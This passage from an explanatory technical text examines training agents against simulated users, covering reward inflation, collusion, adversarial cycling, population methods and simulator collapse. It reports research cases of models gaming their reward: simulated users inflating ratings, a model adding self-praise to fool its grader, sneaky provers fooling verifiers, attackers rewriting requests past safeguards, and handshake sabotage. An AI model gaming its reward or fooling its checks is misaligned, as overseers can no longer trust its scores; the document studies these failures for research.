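The simulator can reach the maximum by rating every reply 5. J then no longer depends on θ, so the agent has nothing left to learn from, as with the solver that always agreed with itself. Before that point, partial inflation is harder to recognise because the reward rises as it would if the agent were improving.

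Moving the ratings to a separate judge removes this shortcut but gives the simulator something else to exploit. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained simulated people on scores from a 3-billion-parameter judge. The simulated people learned to write implausibly long, overly polite replies and to repeat earlier parts of the conversation. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the simulated people learned other tricks. These tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, but it was too expensive to use in training.

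In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model trained to simulate software environments learned to add self-praise to its output, such as a statement that it had filled in every field correctly. The researchers based part of the reward on fixed rules that such phrases couldn't influence.

A frozen rater can also be exploited, given enough training, and there is evidence for updating the rater instead. In *Cooper* (2025), a model trained on mathematics against a frozen rater pushed its training reward close to 1.0, while its accuracy on test problems fell from 58% to below 52%. When the researchers updated the rater alongside the model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58%.

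The effect of updating a rater depends on what it learns from. In Cooper, the updates changed which answers the rater accepted as correct, which closed the loopholes the model had found. A rater trained on the shared reward would learn to widen them, because every inflated score counts as success for both the model and the rater. Keeping a rater accurate requires an independent source of correct judgments. A program can check answers in mathematics, but judging whether a customer is satisfied ultimately requires ratings from people.

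## What happens when the simulated user is rewarded for the agent's failures?

Collusion pays only if both sides gain from the same behaviour. An opposed reward, like the one Long and colleagues gave their simulated client, removes that shared interest:

J_user(θ, φ) = −J_agent(θ, φ)

A simulated customer that makes the agent's job easier, for instance by reciting its whole instruction at the start, now lowers its own score, so training makes this habit rarer. A private code between customer and agent doesn't last either, because the customer gains by breaking it. If training reaches an equilibrium, no customer can push the agent's score below a certain minimum.

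Training may never reach the equilibrium, because each side can keep adapting to the other's latest behaviour without either improving overall. The reward also favours simulated customers who are difficult in ways no real person is, including some whom nobody could help.

### The arithmetic of going in circles

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) analyse a very small game with this problem in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. The paper is about image generators, which are trained to fool a second network that separates real pictures from generated ones, but the arithmetic also applies to an agent and a simulated user with opposing rewards.

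The agent controls a number x and tries to raise its score, xy, while the simulated user controls y and tries to lower that score. For example, x could measure how strongly the agent leans towards reading "by 3" as a landing time rather than a departure time, and y how strongly the user leans towards meaning a landing time. The agent scores well when both lean the same way, and the user gains when they differ. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither can gain by changing its number alone.

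If both sides update at the same moment with step size η, then

new x = x + ηy

new y = y − ηx

Squaring and adding the two lines gives the new squared distance from equilibrium:

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step and the distance by about 0.5%. After 100 steps, the pair is 64% farther from equilibrium than it started. It spirals outward, circling the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, even though each side always moves in the direction that improves its own score. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With η = 0.01, the distance still grows by about 5% over 1,000 steps.

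With alternating updates, the user responds to the agent's new x instead of the old one. The quantity x² + y² + ηxy then stays constant. With η = 0.1, a pair that starts at a distance of 1 from the origin stays between about 0.95 and 1.05, so it neither spirals outwards nor converges.

Under alternating updates, the average of all the positions the pair has visited approaches the equilibrium, because points on opposite sides of the circle cancel. Under simultaneous updates, even the average eventually moves away, because later points lie farther out. Gidel and colleagues also recommend taking a trial step, then using the gradient found there to make the real one. In this game, that brings the pair about 39% closer to equilibrium in 100 steps.

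A developer can approximate the average behaviour of past simulated users by saving old versions and picking one at random for each conversation. Averaging the weights of several neural networks doesn't generally average their behaviour.

### Each version beats the last

Cycling is easier to recognise in a game like rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the airline's agent can have one of three habits, and the simulated customer one of three tactics. She can withhold her deadline until the agent asks for it. She can misstate it when asked, and correct it only if the agent reads the details back. Or she can give every detail at once and leave if the agent doesn't book in its first reply. The invented figures below are the agent's success rates.

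| Agent's habit | Customer withholds | Customer misstates | Customer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books from the first message | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Asks a list of questions, then books | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Reads the details back, then books | 50% | 90% | 10% |

Training starts with an agent that books from the first message and a simulated customer who leaves if she has to wait. The customer learns to withhold her deadline, and the success rate falls from 90% to 10%. The agent learns to ask questions, which brings success back to 90%, and the customer then learns to misstate the deadline. The agent starts reading details back, the customer returns to leaving early, and the agent returns to booking from the first message. Each of these six changes moves the success rate 80 percentage points in favor of the side that made it, but both sides end with the tactics they started with. Averaged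 over the customer's three tactics, the agent's success rate stays at 50% throughout.

A better agent would ask only for missing facts and read back only the answers it had to ask for. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time with each of the three customers. It still earns no more reward than whichever narrow habit suits the customer's current tactic, because that habit also succeeds 90% of the time.

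### Separating skill from cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a precise way to separate the two kinds of change. Let φ(v, w) be the margin by which player v beats player w. In a transitive game, each player has a rating f, and

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a transitive game, a player that beats the latest version also beats every weaker one, so self-play makes steady progress. In a cyclic game, each player's wins and losses cancel, so its average margin is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game, in which both players have the same options, is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on aligning language models, gives the calculation in a proof: a player's rating is its average margin against everyone, and the cyclic part is whatever the ratings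 don't account for.

A game can contain rock-paper-scissors even when one player beats all the others. For example, suppose A beats B by 3 points and C by 1, and B beats C by 1. Each player's rating is its average margin against all three players, counting a tie with itself, so A's rating is 4/3 and B and C each get −2/3. The differences in ratings predict that A beats both others by 2 and that B and C tie. Subtracting these predictions from the actual margins leaves A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, each by 1.

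An agent and a customer have different options, so their game isn't symmetric. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends the split into transitive and cyclic parts to any two-player game by rating each side separately. Here, the ratings would measure the agent's skill and the customer's difficulty. In the airline table, every habit and every tactic averages 50%, so the differences are entirely cyclic. Adding the better agent, which averages 90%, introduces a transitive part.

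Most real games combine differences in skill with cycles of strategies that beat one another. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose picturing such a game as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill form cycles. The top is widest in the middle because there are very many ways to be mediocre, but few ways to play perfectly or lose to everyone. They found this shape in games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II.

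Another experiment tested how many opponents a learner needs. It started with a population of weak strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with a new strategy that beat the population on average. In all of the real games, small populations kept cycling through strategies. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, the population nearly always reached the best strategies. No population size helped in the disc game, an artificial game that is purely cyclic.

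The cycles can be very long when players can communicate. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, because players can use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following and then win or lose on purpose. A conversation offers at least as much room for signals. These strategies are weak, though, and people would rarely play them. Starting from a model that imitates people should therefore put the learner at a higher skill level, where there are fewer cycles.

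Preventing cycles is less reassuring when the simulated customer earns reward from the agent's failures. The best possible customer by that measure is one nobody can serve, whereas the best possible chess player simply plays excellent chess. Preventing cycles may therefore just make training produce an impossible customer sooner.

### Keeping old opponents

The main remedies for cycling all keep old versions and make the learner face them again. They differ in how they choose the opponents.

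| Method | What it keeps | Whom the learner trains against |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | The latest version | The latest version |
| Fictitious play | Every past version | All of them, equally often |
| Policy-space response oracles | Past versions of each side, and a table of how each pairing scores | A mixture calculated from the table |
| AlphaStar league | Frozen copies of main agents and of agents trained to find weaknesses | A different mixture for each type of agent |

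In the airline example, once all three tactics are in the pool, each narrow habit succeeds 50% of the time and the better agent succeeds 90% of the time, so the agent the developer wants now earns more reward. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of past strategies in fictitious play, a method from 1951, approaches an equilibrium. That result assumes good responses at every step, which reinforcement learning can't guarantee.

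Equal weighting wastes training on opponents the agent already handles. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let the pool's own results set the weights. For an agent and a user, their method would work as follows:

1. Start with one agent and one simulated user.
2. Run conversations between every saved agent and every saved user, and record the average scores in a table.
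3. Calculate how often to use each saved version, for example from the equilibrium of the game in the table.
4. Train a new agent against users drawn at those rates, and a new user against agents drawn the same way.
5. Add both to the pool and repeat.

Fictitious play is the special case in which step 3 gives every past version the same weight. Lanctot and colleagues also give each version a small minimum probability, so that the learner doesn't prepare only for the opponents in one equilibrium. Filling in the table takes a lot of compute, since 50 versions of each side make 2,500 pairings. In the worst case, the pool has to contain every strategy, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

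Balduzzi and colleagues compared several such methods on two games about dividing limited resources, where cycles are common. The last agent from plain self-play did worst. But the full collection of agents that self-play had produced slightly beat fictitious play in one of the games, so just saving old versions can help a lot. Their own method, which did best, trains each strong agent against the opponents it already beats to produce a varied group of specialists. Such a group is less useful to an airline that needs a single agent for all its customers.

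The largest of these experiments was AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II system. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained twelve agents at once for 44 days and saved almost 900 frozen players. The three main agents played 35% of their games against the latest agents and 50% against past players, with more games against those that often beat them. The remaining 15% were against past exploiters and older main agents they could no longer beat. Three "main exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" trained to find strategies that no player in the pool could beat.

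Vinyals and colleagues checked for cycling with a tournament among all the players saved during training. The mixture of players that was hardest to exploit consisted mostly of recent ones, which suggests little cycling or forgetting, because cycling would keep bringing old players back into the mixture. The main agents also improved against test opponents that followed particular human strategies and were held out of training. In a smaller comparison, plain self-play produced strong agents that were more likely to lose to their own past versions.

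AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. But StarCraft's rules limit what an opponent can do, and its training also penalised agents for departing from play learned from human games. A simulated customer has no such limits unless the developer adds them.

### Has anyone measured cycling in language?

"Adversarial" training of simulated users often means something milder than rewarding the agent's failures. *Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation* (Keizer, Dockes and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated restaurant customer against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish real users' replies from simulated ones. The simulator earned more reward when the discriminator rated its replies as more likely to be real. The researchers then froze the simulator and trained agents against it.

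Agents trained with the study's best adversarial simulator succeeded in 82.9% of dialogues when tested on a range of simulators, compared with 74.6% for agents trained with the best simulator that had only learned to imitate recorded users. Almost all of that gain came from tests with one rule-based simulator, which could get stuck in a loop. With the neural simulators, the figures were 77.2% and 76.4%. People then held about 200 conversations with each system. They said they got all the information they wanted in 88.2% of conversations with the adversarially trained system and 86.6% with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two of the four adversarial simulators produced worse agents than the imitation-trained simulator did.

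A simulator and a discriminator can cycle just as x and y do, but Keizer and colleagues did not measure this. *DIAL* (2025) applies the approach to large language models. It trains on pairs of replies ranked by the discriminator instead of using the discriminator's score directly as a reward. According to its review of earlier work, one text generator trained on such scores was unstable and needed regular training on human replies.

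Prover-verifier games come closer to an opposed reward. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024), a large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role.

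The researchers trained a new verifier each round on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, much as in fictitious play. They then trained a new prover against that verifier alone. To measure progress, they trained fresh sneaky provers and counted the steps each needed to fool the verifier. The count generally rose over five rounds. When they used a different reward for the prover, the count fell between the first and third rounds and rose again only later. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. The count shows whether verifiers become harder to fool, but it measures cycling only indirectly. A direct measure would require testing each verifier against the provers from every round.

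The relative size of the two models also mattered. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover similar to the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes. This is a reason to be cautious about building the agent and an opposed user from the same model.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested legibility, meaning how easily a reader can check a solution, by giving 75 people 45 seconds per problem to judge whether a solution was correct. As a prover trained only for correct answers improved, people became slower and less accurate at judging its work. The helpful prover's solutions ended up as easy to judge as the original model's. Far more of them were correct, though fewer than with the prover trained only for correctness. The benefit of training against a small model therefore carried over to people. The evidence that sneaky solutions also became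 harder for people to catch is much weaker. It comes from a flawed pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have changed their accuracy.

Safety researchers use a similar contest to make language models harder to misuse. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both an attacker, which rewrites requests to get past safeguards, and a defender, which answers them. A separate model judges the result. The attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. This suggests that the attacker hasn't settled on one trick, but it doesn't rule out cycling, because an attacker and defender that keep returning to old strategies can also produce varied attacks. Researchers could check for cycling directly by testing the final defender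 against attacks from every earlier stage of training.

### Hard customers who can still be helped

Of these projects, only AlphaStar checked directly for cycling, and it did so in StarCraft rather than in conversation. There are more practical answers to the problem of simulated users who make the task impossible. Kirchner and colleagues knew the correct answer to every problem, so they could confirm that the sneaky prover's "wrong" solutions really were wrong. The corresponding check for a simulated customer is that some agent could have completed the task.

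Part of this is easy to automate. A program can search the airline's database for a Thursday flight that lands before 3 p.m. and costs at most $100 extra, and discard the task if there isn't one. The customer must also reveal the necessary facts. She may be vague or impatient, but she has to give her real deadline at some point if the agent handles the conversation well.

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) tests agents with simulated users that ask for services that don't exist, wander off topic, become impatient or send incomplete messages, but still convey everything the agent needs. Leading agents did significantly worse with these users on MultiWOZ and τ-bench, sometimes making up more information or letting the conversation break down. The researchers chose the behaviours themselves instead of using a reward to find them. A developer could combine the two approaches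 by rewarding the simulated user for the agent's failures but restricting it to approved behaviours.

The reward itself can also discourage impossible demands. Suppose a frozen reference agent talks to the same simulated customer, and the customer's reward is

R_user = S_reference − S_agent

where S is each agent's success rate. A customer who withholds her deadline might defeat the current agent 90% of the time and the reference agent only 10%, which earns her 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A customer whom nobody can help earns 0 − 0 = 0. The weakness of this rule is that the reference agent sets the limit. A customer whom a good human agent could have helped also earns nothing if the reference agent always fails with her.

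A simpler version controls which customers the agent practises with. AlphaStar's training sometimes weighted opponents by p(1 − p), where p is the learner's chance of winning. This weight is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. The same weighting would drop customers the agent always satisfies and customers it never satisfies. The second group could include realistic customers the agent has not yet learned to serve, so the developer would have to bring them back later.

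Agents don't necessarily learn from tasks they can solve. *Not Every User Says It All* also trained agents with its partly inaudible customers. When the reward only compared whole attempts, these agents served such customers no better than agents trained with fully audible ones. Results improved on one of two benchmarks when the agent wrote down, before each action, what it still needed from the user and received credit for individual steps. Making the simulated user harder to serve may achieve little if the reward doesn't credit the specific questions that helped.

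A simulated customer can be unrealistic even when the task is solvable. A customer who sends 29 messages about the weather before revealing her deadline passes every check described here.

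## Does training with many different simulated users help?

An agent trained with many simulated customers gains less from learning the habits of any one of them. In the earlier example of the ambiguous "by 3", the agent gets more reward by booking without asking if every simulated customer means the landing time. If half of them mean landing and half mean departure, it gets more reward by asking, even though the developer measures success the same way.

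The argument holds only if the agent can't tell which kind of customer it has. If customers who mean landing always open with "Hi" and the others with "Hello", the agent can learn a private convention for each group and keep booking immediately. The agent may therefore learn less from a handful of simulators with recognisable styles than their number suggests.

### The average and the worst case

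Write φ₁ to φ_K for the K simulated users in the population. Most projects train the agent to maximize its average score with them:

J_avg(θ) = (1/K) · Σₖ J_agent(θ, φₖ)

A more cautious developer could maximize the score with whichever user the agent serves worst:

J_min(θ) = minₖ J_agent(θ, φₖ)

Suppose there are ten simulated customers. A fast agent succeeds 95% of the time with nine of them and never with the tenth, who mentions her deadline only at the end. A careful agent succeeds 80% of the time with all ten. The fast agent has the better average, 85.5%, but its worst case is zero. The average gives little weight to unusual customers, and even less each time the developer adds a near-copy of an easy customer.

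The worst-case objective, J_min, depends only on the customer the agent serves worst. If the careful agent improved to 95% with nine customers and stayed at 80% with the tenth, J_min would not change. If one of the ten is impossible to serve, every agent scores zero and J_min provides no training signal. Both objectives also leave out customers who aren't in the population, so the choice of which customers to include usually matters more than the choice of objective.

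### Partners from separate training runs

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, built a population for the kitchen game Overcooked without recording any people. They called the method Fictitious Co-Play, and it has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play in separate runs that differ only in their random starting values.
2. Save three versions from each run: the untrained agent, the agent at the point where it earned half its final reward, and the finished agent.
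3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with a partner drawn at random for each game.

Because the runs are separate, they can settle on different conventions, such as moving clockwise or anticlockwise. The saved versions add partners with different levels of skill without extra training. Since the partners are frozen, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

The researchers compared this with population play, in which 32 agents learn together through random pairings. Agents that share a reward and keep meeting each other have an incentive to play the same way, so the population ends up similar to a single self-play agent. The same could happen to a group of simulated users that all learn alongside one agent.

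The new agent needed weak partners in training to do well. Together, the agent and a model that imitates people delivered 10.6 soups per game. They delivered only 4.7 when the agent's training left out the untrained and half-trained partners. When the agent played with an untrained partner, the same change cut deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0. An agent trained only with experts has never had to cope with a partner who stands still, which people in the later study often did.

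Adding more runs also helped, but less than including early versions from each run. Strouse and colleagues report 8.4 deliveries with four runs, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. Four runs with early versions did much better than 32 runs without them.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents from all the methods. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with agents trained by self-play, population play or Carroll and colleagues' method of training with an imitated human. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though only narrowly over the agent trained with an imitated human (p = 0.047). It used the two cooking pots about as evenly as people do, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one.

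For the airline, the equivalent of an early version would be a customer who forgets details, answers the wrong question or stops replying. A small model, or one instructed to behave this way, would be closer to that than a saved copy of an untrained language model, which would produce gibberish.

### Handshakes and sabotage

Fictitious Co-Play leaves variety to chance. Rewarding partners for being different seems an obvious improvement, but it gives them something new to exploit.

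The simplest such reward is for taking different actions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) point out that two pairs of cooks can take different routes around a kitchen while dividing the work in the same way. A simulated customer could earn this reward by replacing "Hi" with "Good morning". In one of their test games, many strategies lead to one outcome and only one strategy leads to another. Rewarding different actions usually produced several strategies that led to the first outcome and none that led to the second.

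They therefore measured difference by incompatibility. If two pairs can swap partners without losing points, whatever distinguishes them doesn't matter to the task. Each new pair trains to maximize

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α · J(πₙ, π*)

Here πₙ is the new pair's policy, π* is the earlier policy it works best with, and α sets the weight on incompatibility. The objective rewards the new pair for scoring well together and poorly with π*.

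Two pairs of cooks can easily look completely incompatible while using the same strategy. One cook in a pair puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. Its own partner has learned to pick the plate up, but a stranger leaves it there. If the plate stays put, the cook sabotages the game, for example by doing nothing until time runs out. Sarkar and colleagues call the opening move a handshake, and it barely lowers the pair's own score.

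Handshakes would be even easier in conversation. A simulated customer could open with "Good day to you" and give a false deadline unless the agent replies "And to you". A population of such customers, each requiring a different reply, would score very high on incompatibility, but an agent trained with them would only learn which reply to give each one.

The remedy, mixed-play, makes a failed handshake uninformative. Each mixed-play game begins with a phase of random length in which the moves come partly from the pair playing together and partly from play with a stranger. The pair then finishes the game together and earns reward for doing well. A cook who sees an untouched plate may therefore still be about to play with its own partner, and sabotage would lower its own score. The full objective becomes

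J(πₙ, πₙ) − α · J(πₙ, π*) + β · J_mixed(πₙ, π*)

where β is the weight on mixed-play. The researchers tested several weights in a game where two players stand on a line with five positions. Both must move on every turn, and they score best by landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty, so it is a clear sign of sabotage.

| β | Score with own partner (best possible: 2.0) | Games with the earlier pair where a player steps off | Games with the earlier pair that reach a perfect score |
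|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 1.904 | 0% | 24% |

A small weight β is enough to stop players from stepping off. Too large a weight pushes the new pair back towards the convention it was supposed to avoid, so a developer has to tune β for each task.

Sarkar and colleagues then generated eight conventions for a ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen and trained an agent on all of them. Twenty-five people played with it and with three alternatives. The agent averaged 3.68 points, compared with 2.48 for an agent trained on conventions generated without mixed-play, 2.24 for one whose partners had been rewarded for different actions, and 2.08 for one trained by self-play. Teams of a participant and an expert human averaged 3.25. The agent's advantage is clear over the other agents (p < 0.001) but borderline over the human expert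 (p = 0.045).

People used only some of the eight conventions. Of the situations that clearly matched one convention, half matched the first, which came from ordinary self-play, and none matched three of the others. Twenty of the 25 players followed the first convention more than any other. But no player followed a single convention throughout, which is probably why an agent that knew several did better.

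Mixed-play would be simple to try with simulated customers. A developer could have a mismatched agent and customer start a conversation, then have a matched pair finish it.

### Sampled partners and invented partners

A population of separate partners leaves out the styles of play that fall between them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tried to cover those styles with a generative model. One network compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers, z, that describe how a player behaved. Another predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. A new z is then drawn at random for every practice game, which gives the agent a new partner each time, including partners whose styles fall between the recorded ones. The agent maximizes its average score over all values of z instead of over K fixed partners.

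Eighty people played with the resulting agents in two difficult kitchens. In the table, the score before each arrow is for an agent trained directly with the listed partners or with a model that imitates them. The score after the arrow is for an agent trained with a generative model of the same partners.

| Source of the training partners | One-recipe kitchen | Two-recipe kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 → 57.9 | 34.4 → 65.4 |
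| Incompatible conventions with mixed-play | 56.9 → 72.2 | 27.1 → 34.7 |
| Population rewarded for varied actions | 76.2 → 81.1 | 64.0 → 88.3 |
| Recordings of people | 53.5 → 59.7 | 85.3 → 77.5 |

The generative model helped in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception, with recordings of people in the two-recipe kitchen, and the gain from 76.2 to 81.1 could both be due to chance. A version that combined simulated games with a small number of human games did best in both kitchens, with 91.1 and 93.1.

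A generative model can't produce kinds of partners that are missing from the population it was trained on, which Liang and colleagues sum up as "garbage in, garbage out". In the two-recipe kitchen, agents can make onion soup or tomato soup, and mixing the ingredients can ruin a pot. Mixed-play discourages a population from containing both onion cooks and tomato cooks, because when they meet they can reach a position they can't recover from. The population had no partner that used tomatoes, and the generative model trained on it produced none.

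The first row of the table is harder to explain. Strouse and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play beat training with an imitated human, but here it did far worse in both kitchens. Although Liang and colleagues used eight training runs instead of 32, that reduction lowered deliveries by only about 14% in the original tests.

*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason. In the paper's own version of Fictitious Co-Play, the separate runs mostly produced partners that fetched onions. The new agent rarely had to fetch any, so it never learned to, and it scored zero with its worst test partner. Runs with different random starting values can still settle on the same division of labour, and the population then contains only one strategy at several levels of skill.

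Their method, PopGen, has a language model invent the partners. The model writes many short descriptions of partners, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot, and selects the best. It turns each description into a program, and a second model watches the program play and checks whether it follows the description. A third model gives feedback for the next attempt. The researchers freeze the finished programs and train an agent with them, pairing it more often with the partners it does badly with, as a compromise between training for the average case and training for the worst case.

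To test how many different partners the agent needs, the researchers filled eight places in the population with copies of one, two, three, four, six or eight programs. Every agent trained with one or two programs failed completely with at least one unfamiliar test partner. With three or more, the worst-case score rose well above zero, averaging as much as 39. The average score rose by 34% with the addition of a fourth program and then levelled off.

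A population size of four is probably specific to Overcooked, which has about four jobs to divide: loading the pot, starting it, filling a dish and serving. Customers can differ in patience, vocabulary, honesty, memory and much else, so training for conversation would need a larger population.

In four games, agents trained with PopGen partners had the highest average and worst-case scores. In two of the games, though, their averages overlap with those of agents trained on incompatible conventions. Worst-case scores also varied greatly between runs. In Overcooked, the mean worst-case score was 31.2 with a standard deviation of 44.6, so some runs must have done very badly with at least one partner. All the test partners were programs, and Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that only a study with people could confirm that the benefit extends to human partners.

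The number of descriptions would also overstate how varied such a population is, because the researchers found that the programs behaved as described in only about two thirds of games.

### Simulator collapse

An agent can overfit to a simulated user with a narrow range of behaviour, which is called simulator collapse. In August 2026, Yu and colleagues traced this to the language model that plays the user and gave a theoretical account of it. Such a model is "mode-collapsed", a problem that the kitchen games don't have. It keeps producing one dominant kind of response where real people would vary.

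An invented example shows how it can mislead training. Suppose some customers answer a question about deadlines directly and others answer vaguely. A hasty agent asks once and books, and it succeeds with 90% of direct customers and 20% of vague ones. A patient agent asks again when the answer is vague, and it succeeds with 85% of both. If p is the share of direct customers, the hasty agent's success rate is

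0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

The patient agent succeeds 85% of the time, and the hasty agent does better only if more than about 93% of users answer directly. With a collapsed simulator that answers directly 98% of the time, the hasty agent succeeds 88.6% of the time, so training favours it. If 60% of real customers answer directly, the hasty agent succeeds with 62% of all customers and the patient one with 85%.

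A simulator that was direct 80% of the time would still not match real customers, but the hasty agent would score 76% with it, so the patient agent would win. The simulator only has to show the neglected behaviour often enough to change which agent wins. This is encouraging for the population approach, because developers rarely know the true proportions.

One of the two remedies that Yu and colleagues propose, Verbalized Sampling, broadens the simulator without training it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Verbalized Sampling*, where they trace mode collapse to the human ratings used to train language models. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, so training concentrates the model on typical replies. With Verbalized Sampling, the developer asks the model to write several replies instead of one and to state a probability for each. For the airline, the request might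 be "Write five answers this customer could give, with the probability of each." The probabilities are the model's guesses, not measured frequencies. A program uses them to pick one answer at random, so a vague or irritated answer sometimes comes up.

The other remedy, co-training, trains the agent with a population of simulators that also learn, to keep the agent from overfitting to any one simulator's dominant behaviour.

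Yu and colleagues tested both remedies on Persuasion for Good, in which one side tries to persuade the other to give to charity; on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench; and on CooperBench, which tests cooperation. Compared with training against a single simulator, Verbalized Sampling raised success with held-out simulators by up to 9%, and co-training by up to 14%. The gain was similar in a study with real users. Both remedies also preserved the variety in the agent's strategies, which shrank when it trained with one simulator. The researchers released their training software, SCOPE.

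This is the most direct evidence so far that joint training can help with language models, and the result with people makes it much stronger. The figures are the largest gains, so a developer should expect less on a typical task. Co-training also differs from Verbalized Sampling by both using several simulators and updating them, so the step from 9% to 14% doesn't by itself show that updating the simulators was worthwhile.

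A population of simulators also protects better against arbitrary conventions than against collusion. Separate simulators are unlikely to settle on the same secret meaning for "by 3", so a private code stops earning reward. But reciting the whole instruction in the first message makes the agent's job easier with any simulator. If every simulator is rewarded when the agent succeeds, they can all learn to do this, and the average score across the population will rise as smoothly as with one simulator. So the developer still has to choose the simulators' reward carefully.

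### Is one good simulator enough?

Training with a single simulator sometimes works. Qian and colleagues describe an open-source model with 32 billion parameters as a "transferable" training partner, even though agents learned more easily with the stronger GPT-4o. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that an agent trained to persuade a simulator that had an explicit psychological structure also succeeded with models not used in its training. In the LOGIGEN experiment, raising one simulator's temperature was enough to produce a more robust agent.

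These results suggest that the range of behaviour matters more than the number of models producing it. They are weaker evidence about people, because the unfamiliar partners in the persuasion study were also language models. Nicholas Tomlin, one of Yu's co-authors, argues in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* that practice with a model not trained to be human-like teaches an agent only narrow ways of working with other models.

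Varying single replies may also be the wrong kind of variety. *SafeTalkCoach* (2026), a project that simulates conversations between parents and teenagers about sexual health, argues that methods such as Verbalized Sampling mainly diversify individual responses. If each of a customer's replies is sampled separately, the customer could be irritable in one message and chatty in the next, and an agent would never learn to recognise an impatient person and adjust. *SafeTalkCoach* varies the scenario and the speakers' behaviour as well as the wording. The airline could similarly choose a customer's temperament before the conversation and keep it to the end.

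More variety can also make simulated users less realistic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much variety produces random, unhelpful responses. Teiletche and colleagues measured the trade-off for descriptions of Overcooked players and similar agents. Requesting each description separately gave a quality score of 14.45 out of 15 and a diversity score of 0.446. Verbalized Sampling raised diversity to 0.726 but lowered quality to 12.03. PopGen's extra selection step brought quality back up to 12.74 with the same diversity.

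### Shared blind spots

Gemini 3 Pro judged quality in that comparison, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote PopGen's descriptions. If both models overlook a certain kind of player, the population will lack that kind of player and the quality score will not reflect its absence. The same problem affects any set of simulators built on similar language models.

Most of these models were trained in similar ways. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026), developers train assistants to give thorough, well-organised answers without ambiguity or grammatical mistakes, while real users phrase things in their own ways and often put little effort into their messages. Google Research attributes simulated users' excessive patience and wordiness to this training. Five assistant models asked to play the customer may therefore differ in personality but all be too patient.

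In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success on τ-bench's retail tasks changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. But simulators that differ from each other can still deviate from real people's behavior in the same direction.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose each of K simulators misjudges the agent's success with real customers by some error of similar typical size, and the correlation between any two simulators' errors is ρ. Averaging them reduces the random error only as much as averaging this many independent simulators would:

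K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With ten simulators and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.8. With a hundred, it is just under 2, and it can't exceed 2 however many simulators are used. Adding simulators doesn't reduce an error that all of them share.

The τ-bench comparison by Phan and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that the shared error can be large. The three commercial models agreed closely, yet all gave success rates for the agent that were about 20 points too high. The models without assistant training gave rates that were too low. An equal mixture of the two kinds would have come within about three points of the true rate, but only because their errors cancel. The agent would still be practising with some customers who are too easy and others who are too hard.

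## Does human data keep the pair close to real behaviour?

Developers need records of what people do to correct an error that all simulators share. They can use these records to penalize a simulated user for departing from human behaviour, or interrupt its reward training with rounds of training to imitate people. They can also train the simulated user on human conversations beforehand and then freeze it.

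### A price on departing from human behaviour

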